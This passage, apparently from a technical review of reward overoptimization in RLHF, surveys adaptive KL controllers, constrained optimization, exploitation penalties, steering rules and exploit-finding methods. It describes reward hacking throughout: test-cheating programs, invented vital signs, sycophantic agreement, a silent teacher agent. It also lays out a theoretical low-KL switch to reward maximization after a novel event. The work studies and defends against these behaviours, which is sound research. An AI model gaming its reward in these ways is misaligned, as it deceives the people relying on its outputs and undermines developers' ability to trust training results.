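The pressure at which true reward starts to fall depends on the prompt, the model and even the random seed of the training run. A schedule fixed in advance applies one guess to all of them, while an adaptive rule adjusts the pressure in response to measurements taken during the run. How well the adaptive rule works depends mostly on what it measures.

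### Holding the KL divergence at a target

The best-known adaptive rule for language models dates from 2019. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on human comparisons of its outputs. They noticed that runs with the same KL coefficient β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made the models hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let β vary:

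$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t).$$

If the divergence is 9 and the target is 6, the relative error is 0.5. The rule clips this to 0.2 and raises β by 2%, which slightly reduces the optimization pressure. If the divergence is 6.6, the error is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. If the divergence is well below the target, β falls by 2% at each adjustment until the divergence nears the target.

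This makes the controller slow, because β needs at least 35 adjustments to double. In the experiment on restricting the direction of updates, ordinary training drove the proxy reward to about 0.9 within roughly 50 steps. A controller that acted once per step could have multiplied β by at most 2.7 in that time. The rule in *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic*, which multiplies β by 1.5, would exceed that increase after three adjustments, but a faster rule is more likely to overshoot.

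Even the standard controller can overcorrect. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes a run with adaptive KL control in which the reward began to drop partway through. The model had moved far from its starting point, and the KL penalty had grown until it dominated the reward. By then, the model was mostly learning to reduce the penalty. Because the reward was a proxy, the answers may not have become worse even though it fell.

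A KL target solves the problem Ziegler and colleagues were addressing. On the curves that Gao and colleagues fitted, a model keeps most of the possible gain anywhere between half and double the best divergence. A controller can hold a run within that range regardless of the seed, which a fixed number of steps cannot guarantee. But the developer still has to choose the target without any guidance from the controller.

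### Holding each reward at the point where it stops helping

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) adjusted the pressure according to the rewards themselves. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations using two proxy rewards. One, METEOR, scores how closely a reply's wording matches a human's reply, and the other scores whether the two replies have the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other automatic measures of wording and variety as a stand-in for the true reward.

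When they trained on either proxy alone, the true reward rose and then fell. They call the proxy's value when the true reward peaked its proxy point. The two proxies are correlated, so the best pair of values differed from the proxy points found separately. They found the best pair by fitting a surface to the results of several training runs and locating its maximum.

Training then keeps the model as close as possible to the base model, on the condition that each proxy stays at its proxy point. This reverses the usual arrangement, where training maximizes the reward and a KL penalty holds it back. Each proxy has a weight μ, known as a Lagrange multiplier, which changes during training:

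$$\mu_i \;\leftarrow\; \mu_i + \eta\,(\theta_i - v_i).$$

Here $v_i$ is the current average of proxy $i$, $\theta_i$ is its proxy point and $\eta$ is a step size. While the proxy is below its proxy point, its weight rises and the model learns to increase the proxy. Once the proxy is above that point, the weight falls. In the version that worked best, the weight could become negative, and training would then push the proxy back down.

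This version reached a higher true reward than standard training with constant weights on the two proxies. The comparison was reasonably fair because each method used ten preliminary runs, the baseline to choose its weights and this version to find the proxy points. The baseline also adjusted its KL coefficient to keep the divergence near a target, so the improvement came from controlling the rewards as well as the divergence, not just from having an adaptive rule. Moskovitz and colleagues' method also remained more stable than the baseline when they trained three times as long as the settings had been tuned for.

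The method needs accurate proxy points, however. With thresholds 10% too low, the true reward rose faster at first but leveled off at a lower value. Results were also worse with thresholds 10% too high, because training pushed the proxies past the point where they were useful. Another version searched for the thresholds during a single run by periodically checking the true reward and moving the thresholds toward better results. It performed well with far less computation, but the range of plausible thresholds was small, so the search may have started close to a good answer.

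All these experiments used a small model, two simple rewards and an automatic substitute for human judgment. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) implements the method with a language model as the reward model, but still relies on a gold reward model to find the proxy point.

### Delays and oscillation in learned multipliers

A multiplier changes gradually, so it can keep applying pressure after it is no longer needed. Moskovitz and colleagues found that momentum, a common technique that carries part of each update into the next, left the weights too high for too long once a proxy had reached its threshold, so they used little or none. They also passed the weights through a smooth function that limits their size. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* reports that this function caused a similar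 delay, and its implementation instead cuts the weights off at −1 and 1.

The mathematical guarantees have a related weakness, because they usually apply to the average of all the models produced during a run. Suppose a developer allows exploitation in 20% of answers, and training alternates between a model that exploits in 40% and one that never does. The average meets the limit, but the developer can release only one model, and it might be the one that exploits in 40% of answers. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) makes this criticism and adds that averaging weights is impractical for large models. It replaces the learned multiplier, which can drift during training, with a fixed penalty that applies only while the measured expected cost is above a threshold.

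Another answer is to keep the multipliers but change how they are updated. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) aims to prove that the last model in the run converges, not only the average. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) moves the tradeoff between reward and cost to generation time, so the base model's weights do not change.

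### GARDO and penalties on suspicious images

A single KL coefficient penalizes good and bad departures from the base model alike. *GARDO* applies the penalty only to images whose proxy rewards look suspicious. The method compares how each image ranks within its training batch under the proxy and under two other reward models, an aesthetic score and ImageReward:

$$U(x) = w_{\text{proxy}}(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(w_{\text{aesthetic}}(x) + w_{\text{ImageReward}}(x)\big).$$

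Each w is the share of the batch that the image outscores. An image that beats 95% of the batch on the proxy but only 30% and 40% on the other two models has U = 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60. A high U means that the image ranks much higher on the proxy than on the other models. Only the images with the highest U, about 10% of the batch, receive the KL penalty, and training can reinforce the rest without it.

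A second mechanism replaces the reference model with the current model when the KL divergence between them exceeds a threshold, or after a set number of steps. Otherwise the KL penalty would grow as the model improved, until it prevented further learning. A third mechanism gives extra weight to good images that differ from the others in their group.

The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after 2,000 training steps on GenEval, which checks whether an image contains the right objects in the right numbers, colors and positions. HPSv3 and PickScore are preference models not used in training.

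| Model | GenEval (target) | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.84 |
| No KL penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 22.06 | 15.91 |
| Constant β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the diversity component | 0.95 | 8.61 | 22.10 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 24.95 |

Training without a penalty raised the target score and lowered the others, as expected from exploitation. GARDO reached the same target score with much less damage to the others, though its HPSv3 score still fell below the base model's. The constant penalty preserved image quality best but achieved little more than half the gain in target score.

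A constant between zero and 0.01 might have given a better balance, but the comparison includes none. To match GARDO, such a constant would have to recover about 70% of the difference in HPSv3 between the two constant settings with almost no loss on the target. That seems unlikely, but a few more training runs would have settled it.

In another test, the researchers trained models to draw between one and nine objects, then asked them to draw ten. The base model succeeded 1% of the time. Training with a constant penalty (β = 0.04) raised this to 9%, training with no penalty to 28%, and GARDO to 38%. These results support the argument that a strong uniform penalty blocks useful learning as well as exploitation.

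Each reset of the reference makes it easier for the model to move further from the original, so after many resets the total distance has no fixed limit. If the model has already begun to exploit the proxy, the new reference will include that behavior. The disagreement score therefore has to provide most of the protection, but it fails when the other reward models share the proxy's mistake. If all three models overrate an image, its U is near zero and it receives almost no penalty.

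### A multiplier on an exploitation score

*IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses the rule closest to a direct measurement of exploitation. It repairs a language model that has already learned to exploit its reward. It compares the trained model's answers with the base model's and infers a reward function that would explain the difference. It then divides this inferred reward into parts using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks internal activations into separate features. Some features might correspond to useful detail and others to padding or needless warnings.

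To find the harmful features, a developer supplies a small set of answers already known to be exploits. Features that contribute unusually strongly to the reward of those answers make up the exploitation score, $R_{\text{hack}}$, and the rest make up the clean reward. Further training maximizes the clean reward while keeping the average exploitation score below a ceiling ε, typically 10% to 20% of its original value. The weight on the exploitation score follows

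$$\mu \;\leftarrow\; \max\big(0,\; \mu + \alpha\,(\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{hack}}] - \varepsilon)\big),$$

where α is a step size. The penalty tightens while exploitation is above the ceiling and relaxes when it is below.

Beigi and colleagues compared this rule with a version that subtracts a constant multiple of the exploitation score. In a test with a gold reward model as the true reward, the results were:

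| Method | True reward | Gap between proxy and true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the proxy alone | 3.52 | 1.86 |
| Constant KL penalty | 3.78 | 1.42 |
| Clean reward only | 4.21 | 0.62 |
| Constant penalty on exploitation score | 4.38 | 0.41 |
| Adaptive penalty on exploitation score | 4.35 | 0.45 |

Nearly all the improvement came from the exploitation score, and making its weight adaptive brought no visible further improvement. The adaptive rule did slightly better in a test of wordiness, winning 68.5% of comparisons at matched length compared with 67.2% for the constant penalty, and slightly worse in a test of needless refusals. Its practical advantage is that users don't have to tune the penalty's weight, although they still have to choose the ceiling.

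The method needs roughly 100 to 500 labeled exploits, so it works best against problems the developer already knows about. It also runs only after the original training has finished. Beigi and colleagues leave open the problem of using it during that training, which could prevent exploitation instead of correcting it afterward.

### Adjusting steering strength token by token

Adaptive rules can also adjust pressure within a single answer. In *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024) found that the best steering strength depends heavily on the property being steered. They asked Mistral 7B, a small language model, to name two types of desert biomes and steered it toward Italian at the first token only. The answer began with "Due", Italian for "two", then continued in English as "Due to the arid climate". Steering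 throughout the answer kept the model in Italian, but too much steering produced nonsense.

Their rule measures how much steering would change the next token. At each step, the model computes its next-token probabilities without steering and again with strong steering. The strength is the KL divergence between the two distributions, up to a maximum of 2. (The calculation includes only the more probable tokens.)

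Suppose the unsteered model would choose an English word 90% of the time and an Italian word 10%, while strong steering reverses these probabilities. The KL divergence is about 1.76, so the rule sets the steering strength to 1.76. Once the answer is well under way in Italian, the model might choose Italian words 95% of the time without steering and 98% with it. The divergence, and so the steering strength, then falls to about 0.016. Scalena and colleagues report that adjusting the strength this way kept strong control over several properties at once, such as language and safety, with little loss of fluency.

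When KL divergence is large, the 2019 controller reduces the pressure because the model has already moved far in training, whereas this rule increases it because steering would still have a big effect. The rule suits a property that the designer definitely wants, but it would be a poor defense against a flawed reward. If the steering direction led toward an exploit, the rule would push hardest where the push would change the answer most. KL divergence does not measure harm, and Scalena and colleagues steered the model toward unsafe answers as well as safe ones.

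Another rule, adaptive activation steering, relies on a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations. As Zhu and Zhu implement it, the strength is

$$c_t = 12\,(1 - p_t),$$

where $p_t$ is the probe's score, from 0 to 1, for the desired property. A score of 0.2 gives a strength of 9.6, and a score of 0.9 gives 1.2. This rule could limit exploitation if the probe recognized honest work, since it would intervene only when the model departed from it. This rule and Scalena and colleagues' are the two adaptive policies that did not consistently beat short prefixes in Zhu and Zhu's tests.

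That result may understate the benefit of adaptive steering. Zhu and Zhu took the main settings of both rules from earlier papers but tuned the prefix's strength for each model and task. Scalena and colleagues' rule also tends to concentrate its steering early in the answer, so a short prefix may achieve much of the same effect without the extra computation. In that case, measurement matters most for properties like language, where the model can revert after a good start.

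### Adaptive guidance scales for images

Image generators have adaptive rules as well, but their designers wanted better or faster images and did not set out to prevent exploitation. The rules apply to classifier-free guidance, the standard way of making an image follow its prompt. At each denoising step, the model makes one prediction with the prompt, $v_c$, and one without it, $v_u$. The sampler then moves in the direction

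$$v_u + w\,(v_c - v_u).$$

The guidance scale w determines how strongly the prompt affects the image. The difference between the two predictions determines the direction of the push, without a separate reward model.

Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *RAAG*, measure the size of that difference relative to the prediction without the prompt. They found that this ratio, ρ, is highest at the first steps, where strong guidance can magnify small errors, and then drops quickly. They set the scale with

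$$w = 1 + (w_{\max} - 1)\,e^{-\alpha\rho}.$$

With illustrative settings of $w_{\max}$ = 10 and α = 5, a ratio of 0.3 gives a guidance scale of about 3.0, and a ratio of 0.05 gives about 8.0. In the paper's tests on Stable Diffusion 3.5, 10 steps with this rule produced images about as good as 30 steps with constant guidance. Because the ratio nearly always starts high and then falls, the rule behaves much like a fixed schedule with weak early guidance, except that it also adjusts to each prompt and starting noise.

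In *Navigating with Annealing Guidance Scale in Diffusion Space*, Yehezkel, Dahary and colleagues (2025) train a small network to choose the guidance scale from the current step and the size of the difference between the model's predictions with and without the prompt. The scale rises and falls during a run, and its path differs for each prompt. For the prompt "Two dogs, one cat", constant guidance produced the wrong number of animals, while the learned rule produced the right number. They report better image quality and prompt matching than earlier methods.

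Both studies support the premise that the right strength varies from one output to another. They provide little evidence about exploitation, because their rules measure how strongly the prompt influences the next step, not whether any score has become misleading.

### Distance and harm

A controller that measures only KL divergence responds to how far the model has moved, regardless of the effect on true reward. In the three-answer example from the start, a tilt at λ = 1 gives a KL divergence of 0.66 and an expected true reward of 0.41. The divergence would be the same if the model raised only the probability of the good answer, to about 56%, or only that of the exploit, to about 16%, but the expected true reward would be about 1.1 in the first case and about −0.6 in the second. A controller with a target of 0.66 would leave β unchanged in all three cases.

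Ziegler and colleagues may have seen reward exploitation in 2019. Their summarization models copied whole sentences from the source text, and human labelers preferred the results to summaries written by people. The researchers suspected that the models were exploiting the labelers' reliance on quick checks, since copying is an easy way to look accurate. The training used a KL penalty, but such a penalty cannot correct a preference for copying.

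Supporters of adaptive rules can reply that an imperfect warning sign can still be useful. Within a single training setup, a large divergence often accompanies exploitation. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used adaptive KL control and discarded every run that ended with a divergence above 20, because larger values tended to accompany repetitive reward hacking. The warning from Gao and colleagues applies to comparisons between optimization methods, which a controller doesn't need to make. A fixed schedule also relies on a signal, the number of steps completed, which usually contains even less information about the state of a particular run.

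Adaptive rules can also replace KL divergence with a signal that tracks harm more closely, as the later training methods do. But these signals require outside information. Constrained RLHF needs periodic access to the true reward, GARDO needs other reward models with different flaws, and IR³ needs examples of the exploits. A developer with any of these could also use it to choose a better constant or repair the reward directly, so an adaptive rule has to outperform those options as well as an ordinary KL penalty.

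## The case that no schedule can repair a wrong reward

Schedules and adaptive rules change how strongly a procedure optimizes a model, but not which outputs the reward favors. If the reward gives the wrong scores to outputs the model can reach, varying the strength may only change how soon the model reaches them. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping theorem avoids this problem only by assuming a limit on how wrong the reward is. Three arguments make the case more precisely, based on exploits that tie with correct answers, rare outputs with enormous scores, and base models that cannot rule out strange behavior.

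### Exploits that score the same as correct answers

Suppose a model writes a correct program with probability 0.09, a program that passes the tests by cheating with probability 0.01, and a failing program the rest of the time. Both passing programs get a reward of 1, and the failing program gets 0. The reward tilt multiplies the probability of both passing programs by the same factor, so their ratio stays at 9 to 1.

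| λ | Correct | Exploit | Failing | Exploits among passing programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.900 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.406 | 0.045 | 0.549 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.849 | 0.094 | 0.057 | 10% |
| No limit | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0 | 10% |

The proof in *Wrong the Same Way* also covers any series of updates that multiply each output's probability by a factor depending only on its reward. Even if a schedule changed that factor at every step, exploits would still make up 10% of passing programs.

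With a pass/fail reward, no intermediate level of pressure is best on any single prompt, either. Pressure shifts the model from failing programs toward passing ones without changing the mix within each group. Full pressure is therefore best if passing programs are better on average, despite the exploits, and no pressure is best if they are worse.

Across many prompts, the overall share of exploits can still change. For example, a base model might pass an easy prompt half the time, with exploits making up 2% of those passes, and a hard prompt 1% of the time, with exploits making up half. Exploits account for about 3% of all passes at first, but 26% once strong pressure makes the model pass both prompts every time. Reducing the pressure would lower that share only because the model would go back to failing the hard prompt.

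### What happens in real training

Training departs from the exact solution because one set of weights serves every prompt. *Wrong the Same Way* studies this with a small transformer that learns single-digit multiplication. The task has 64 problems and only 100 possible answers, so every probability can be computed exactly. For each problem, the checker accepts the right answer and one chosen wrong answer. These wrong answers, the exploits, initially make up 12.8% of accepted answers.

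When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, training cut the exploit share to 2.5%. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, the share ended at 16.0% on average, although it finished below 12.8% in five of the ten runs. Tripling the learning rate in the second case raised the share in all ten runs, by about 60 percentage points on average. The two cases differ because the problems share weights. Training on a problem that rejects a wrong answer makes that answer less likely on every problem, while training on one that accepts it makes it more likely. When each problem had its own copy of the network, the number of problems sharing the error no longer affected the exploit share.

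The tie argument is therefore too strong as a claim about real training, since changing the learning rate alone changed the share of exploits. But this is little help in designing a schedule, because the direction of the change depended on which problems accepted which errors, and a developer who knew that could fix the checker instead. More restraint was not reliably safer either. Where training had suppressed exploits, raising the KL coefficient to 0.3 returned them to their original share and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

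Stopping early might also preserve an exploit that more training would shrink. The paper's analysis suggests that a wrong answer tends to gain probability while the model's pass rate is below a threshold. That threshold is the share of the answer's probability that falls on problems where it is accepted, weighted by how strongly those problems influence one another. An exploit can therefore grow early in training and shrink later as the pass rate rises. This is only a possibility, because the analysis covers just one of several effects of similar size.

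Repairing the checker to reject the one wrong answer it had accepted on every problem left the model up to 38 percentage points more accurate than repairing the same number of scattered errors. The gap was 8 points at the lower learning rate.

Some evidence from larger models suggests that changing the KL penalty alone does little to prevent reward hacking. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains Llama 3.1 8B against a 14-billion-parameter judge that scores answers without reasoning first. It tests KL coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and evaluation by a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking in every case. Each coefficient was held constant, so a schedule might still behave differently, but it would be moving between values that each failed to prevent reward hacking on their own.

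### Rare outputs with enormous scores

*Catastrophic Goodhart* analyzes rewards with heavy-tailed errors, meaning the probability of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Such a reward can give enormous scores to outputs that are rare, but not rare enough for a KL penalty to outweigh those scores.

Suppose the proxy reward X of a random output from the base model satisfies P(X > t) = t⁻² for t ≥ 1. The average score is 2, and outputs that score above t average 2t. Now build a model that usually copies the base model but, with probability w = 1/(ln t)², draws from the outputs above t. Its KL divergence and its gain in expected proxy reward are

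$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \;\le\; w\,\ln\frac{1}{P(X>t)} \;=\; \frac{2}{\ln t}, \qquad \text{gain} \;\approx\; w\,(2t-2).$$

For t = 10⁶, w is about 0.005. The divergence is at most 0.145 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), and the expected proxy reward rises by about 10,500. For t = 10¹², the divergence is at most 0.072 nats and the gain is about 2.6 billion. As t grows, the divergence falls to zero and the gain grows without limit.

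With t = 10⁶, the new model behaves like the base model 99.5% of the time, so if the true reward lies between 0 and 1, its average can change by only about 0.005. "Catastrophic" here means that the proxy reward is huge although almost nothing has improved, not that there is widespread harm.

No choice of β fixes this. The KL coefficient would have to exceed 72,000 for the penalty to outweigh the reward gain from the mixture at t = 10⁶, and even that would be too small for a larger t. The constant Z in the reward-tilted distribution is infinite at every λ above zero, so a schedule has no exact solution to approach. *Catastrophic Goodhart* also conjectures that adaptive control with a fixed KL target would end with a true reward close to the base model's, because giving up quality on ordinary answers would leave more of the KL allowance for extreme scores.

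### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

The proof shows that these bad models exist but doesn't show that training finds them. In the worked example, outputs above a million occur once in a trillion samples, so ordinary training would almost never see one. The theorem also assumes that scores have no upper limit. A language model with a fixed maximum output length has a finite number of possible outputs, so its scores do have a maximum, and the result matters in practice only if that maximum is very large.

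The available tests do not show such heavy tails. Scores from Starling 7B, an open reward model, on 16,000 Llama 7B-chat answers were approximately normally distributed, which means they were light-tailed. A smaller reward model gave a similar result on random strings of tokens, but Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous. A direct search for high-scoring text also found no cheap way to raise the reward. The best example was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require about 13 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. In the worked example, by contrast, a tiny divergence produced an enormous gain.

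But 16,000 samples are too few to show much about what happens once in a million outputs, and the search covered only a small part of the possible texts. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also report that open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts, so they constructed heavy-tailed rewards for their experiments. Heavy tails are more plausible when the reward is an open-ended quantity. *Catastrophic Goodhart* gives the example of a trading agent whose reward is its profit, since financial returns are known to be heavy-tailed.

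### Novel situations and long runs

A KL limit helps only if staying close to the base model is safe. Base language models learn by imitating human text. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that staying close to an imitator does not guarantee staying close to the people it imitates. Suppose people would never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a 1% chance. A model that matches the imitator exactly then has infinite KL divergence from the people, even though its divergence from the imitator is zero.

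In unfamiliar situations, a careful imitator has to give some probability to actions that people would never take, because it lacks the data to rule them out. Cohen and colleagues analyze an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about human behavior and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. One hypothesis might be that people will keep behaving as they always have, and another that they will do so until some event E first happens and then maximize the reward. If the second takes Δ more bits to describe, it starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first. Both predict the same behavior before E, so data from before E doesn't change their relative weight.

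Once E happens, an agent can therefore switch to maximizing the reward while keeping the total KL divergence to no more than Δ ln 2 nats, however long it continues afterward. For Δ = 30, that is about 21 nats, or less than 0.0003 nats per token over a run of 80,000 tokens. More training data makes simple unprecedented events harder to find, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this protection grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

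They also ran an experiment with Mixtral 8x7B as the base model. An agent played a teacher and earned reward when a student, played by the base model, replied in a positive tone. The agent had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation of 256 tokens. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half of the maximum reward. After a few silent turns, the base model predicted more silence, so the agent used most of its budget early and very little later. GPT-3.5, acting as a judge, preferred the base model's conversations to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and to the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

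The exploit occurred even though the researchers raised the KL budget gradually during training, but they did not compare this schedule with a constant budget. They chose a budget because they could not find a constant penalty that worked. A weak penalty no longer restrained the agent once it discovered a high-reward strategy, and a strong one kept it from learning. This is a reason to try a penalty that starts low and rises later.

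When Cohen and colleagues extended the episodes without increasing the total divergence budget, the share of empty responses stayed about the same for the 10-nat agent and rose for the 20-nat agent, even though the divergence per token fell. A limit on the average divergence per token therefore becomes looser as an episode gets longer. At 0.01 nats per token, it allows a total of 2.6 nats over 256 tokens but 800 over 80,000. A rule that adjusts the pressure at each turn could also fail to catch the empty responses, because silence late in a conversation is not unlikely under the base model.

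The theorem concerns an ideal imitator that nobody can build, and the proof does not show that a trained agent would find the low-KL switch. The experiment shows that a small KL budget can allow a lasting change in behavior, but it does not test the claim that nearly optimal behavior is usually simple to describe. The failure it produced, a silent teacher, is also mild.

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the base model instead of the size of the limit. Their pessimistic imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis assigns to it, and with the remaining probability, it asks a human for help. If one of those hypotheses correctly describes human behavior, staying close to this imitator is at least as restrictive as staying equally close to the humans it imitates. No one yet knows how to approximate this imitator efficiently for a language model.

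### Light tails, capped rewards and extra time

*Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that the true reward grows without limit as β falls to zero if the proxy's errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward is itself light-tailed and has no upper limit. In that case, a developer would have little need to reduce optimization pressure.

The independence assumption is hard to defend. The paper describes a proxy that is accurate for very good and very bad outputs but noisy for ordinary ones. If the noise spreads more widely than the true reward, the highest scores go to ordinary outputs whose errors happen to raise their scores, and stronger selection never improves on ordinary quality. Gao and colleagues' overoptimization curves may have a similar cause. Light tails rule out the worst case, but a reward can still rise and then fall, so stopping rules and schedules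 may still help.

Capping the reward also removes the unlimited gains. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a divergence of 0.145 nats can raise the expected proxy by at most √(0.145/2), or 0.27. Capping can also turn the tie argument into protection. In the three-answer example from the start, a cap of 2 would give the exploit the same score as the good answer, which is 99 times as common. The expected true reward at λ = 2 would then be 1.66. Without the cap, it is −3.51 at λ = 2 and 0.49 at the best strength.

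This works only because the exploit is rare. In the coding example, passing programs already earn equal rewards, and 10% of them are still exploits. A cap can also discard important information. *Catastrophic Goodhart* points out that a trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

A different measure of distance can succeed where KL divergence fails. Zhang and colleagues study Rényi divergence, which counts large increases in probability more heavily. Its order-2 version is

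$$D_2(p\,\|\,p_0) = \ln \sum_y \frac{p(y)^2}{p_0(y)}.$$

For the mixture at t = 10⁶, this gives about 17, compared with at most 0.145 for KL divergence, so a limit between those values would allow the mixture under KL divergence but not under this measure. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting Rényi divergence also limits the expected reward for a class of heavy tails, though their proof doesn't cover tails as heavy as the one in this example. In their experiments, higher-order Rényi penalties kept proxy and gold rewards better aligned than KL penalties did.

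Even an ordinary KL limit can give developers more time, because it controls how often exploits occur, though not how extreme they are. Under a limit of 0.145 nats, outputs with a base probability of one in a trillion can make up at most about 0.7% of all outputs. If each one does limited harm, this is useful protection while developers look for the fault in the reward. Slower exploitation may be the best a schedule can offer here, and its value depends on someone using the delay to correct the reward.

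Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, make those corrections during training. Periodically, a language model reads the outputs and writes penalties for bad behaviors that the reward model seems to favor, and a judge applies the penalties to every output. In clinical counseling and creative writing, when they trained on the reward model alone, the reward score kept rising but results on outside benchmarks eventually fell. With the penalties, training stayed useful for longer and produced better benchmark results.

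### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

If a reward model is least reliable on unfamiliar answers, it makes sense to lower their scores. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, do this for best-of-n. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features T(y) on typical answers. When its prediction P(y) is poor, the answer is probably unfamiliar, so the selection rule uses

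$$r(y) - c\,\lVert P(y)-T(y)\rVert^2,$$

where c sets the size of the penalty. They tested the method with Llama 3.2 3B on two sets of mathematics problems and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K's training problems. Each cell below gives the accuracy at the best n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Test | Reward model | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
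|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the ordinary reward model reached 79.3% at its best n. The penalty reached 81.1% even at n = 512, so changing the target worked better than stopping at the best n. On the two harder tests, the penalty worked best without the reward model, which suggests that the reward model's scores hurt the results more than they helped.

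Some of the improvement may come from formatting. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the penalty moved a wrong answer from first to 996th out of 1,000, but that answer had also ignored the required format. A penalty on unfamiliarity could also reject a correct answer that takes an unusual approach.

### Training against the possible errors

Standard robust optimization assumes that the proxy's scores may be wrong by up to a certain amount and maximizes the lowest true reward that this assumption allows. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) argues that this is too cautious and instead minimizes the largest possible regret, the gap between the chosen model and the best model under the same true reward.

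Suppose three answers have proxy scores of 3, 2 and 0, and the errors in those scores could add up to 2. The standard method splits its probability equally between the first two answers. The regret method gives 75% to the first and 25% to the second, so it still uses the proxy's ranking. In training, the regret method adds a bonus for answers that score well but that the model rarely produces.

Wang and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters and measured its improvement with a separate gold reward model. The regret method peaked at a gain of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO (a common algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt), 1.20 for PPO and 0.79 for standard robust optimization. These are peak values, so each method is judged at its best stopping point.

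The regret method uses no KL penalty, but in addition to using a new target, it assumes larger errors as the KL divergence grows. This adjustment improved the results. The gold reward can still decline if training goes too far, so the method still needs a stopping point.

### Finding the exploits before training

The most direct repair is to label the exploits and correct their scores. In the three-answer example, a single label would replace the exploit's proxy reward of 5 with its true reward of −5. The expected true reward would then keep rising toward 2 as λ increases. But an exploit that appears once in a thousand answers is hard to find.

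Dandapanthula and colleagues address this with envelope sampling. For each output, they find the highest probability it could have after training on any reward within a range close to the judge's. They then sample outputs for labeling in proportion to those probabilities. In practice, they optimize a model against the flawed judge, then sample from it in a way that favors its less common outputs. Strong optimization pressure helps at this stage because it reveals rare exploits before the final training run.

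In a simplified model where K bad outputs have a total probability of ε under the base model, finding them all takes on the order of (K/ε) log K labels when sampling from the base model, but only about K log K with envelope sampling. No other sampling method can do substantially better. If ε is 0.001, envelope sampling needs roughly a thousandth as many labels as sampling from the base model.

One test of the method used clinical notes and a judge that rewarded complete documentation, which encouraged models to invent vital signs. Another language model rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing eight labeled notes. When those notes came from the base model, training raised the share of notes with at least three invented vital signs from 1.6% to 19.8%. When they came from envelope sampling, the share fell to 1.0%. The quality score was 0.651 before training. It fell to 0.563 with the base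 model's notes and rose to 0.658 with the envelope-sampled notes, so the main benefit of envelope sampling was avoiding harm.

In a second test, the judge rewarded agreement with a user's mistaken belief. Optimizing for its score raised the error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. At the same optimization pressure, the error rate was still above 33% after 256 labels on base-model samples, but fell to 2.1% after 256 on envelope samples.

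Envelope sampling assumes that the judge's scores are reasonably close to the true reward, which developers usually cannot check. The clinical test also used a language model in place of physicians, so any mistakes it shared with the judge would have gone unnoticed.

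## Does loosening a KL penalty during training beat a constant one?

Loosening the KL penalty partway through training lets a model move further from its base and raises the proxy reward, but a lower constant coefficient does the same. A schedule limits exploitation only if it achieves more true reward than a constant penalty at the same proxy reward or the same KL divergence. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues tested this most directly in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which compared constant penalties, a falling coefficient and a related method called reference resets.

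### Reference resets

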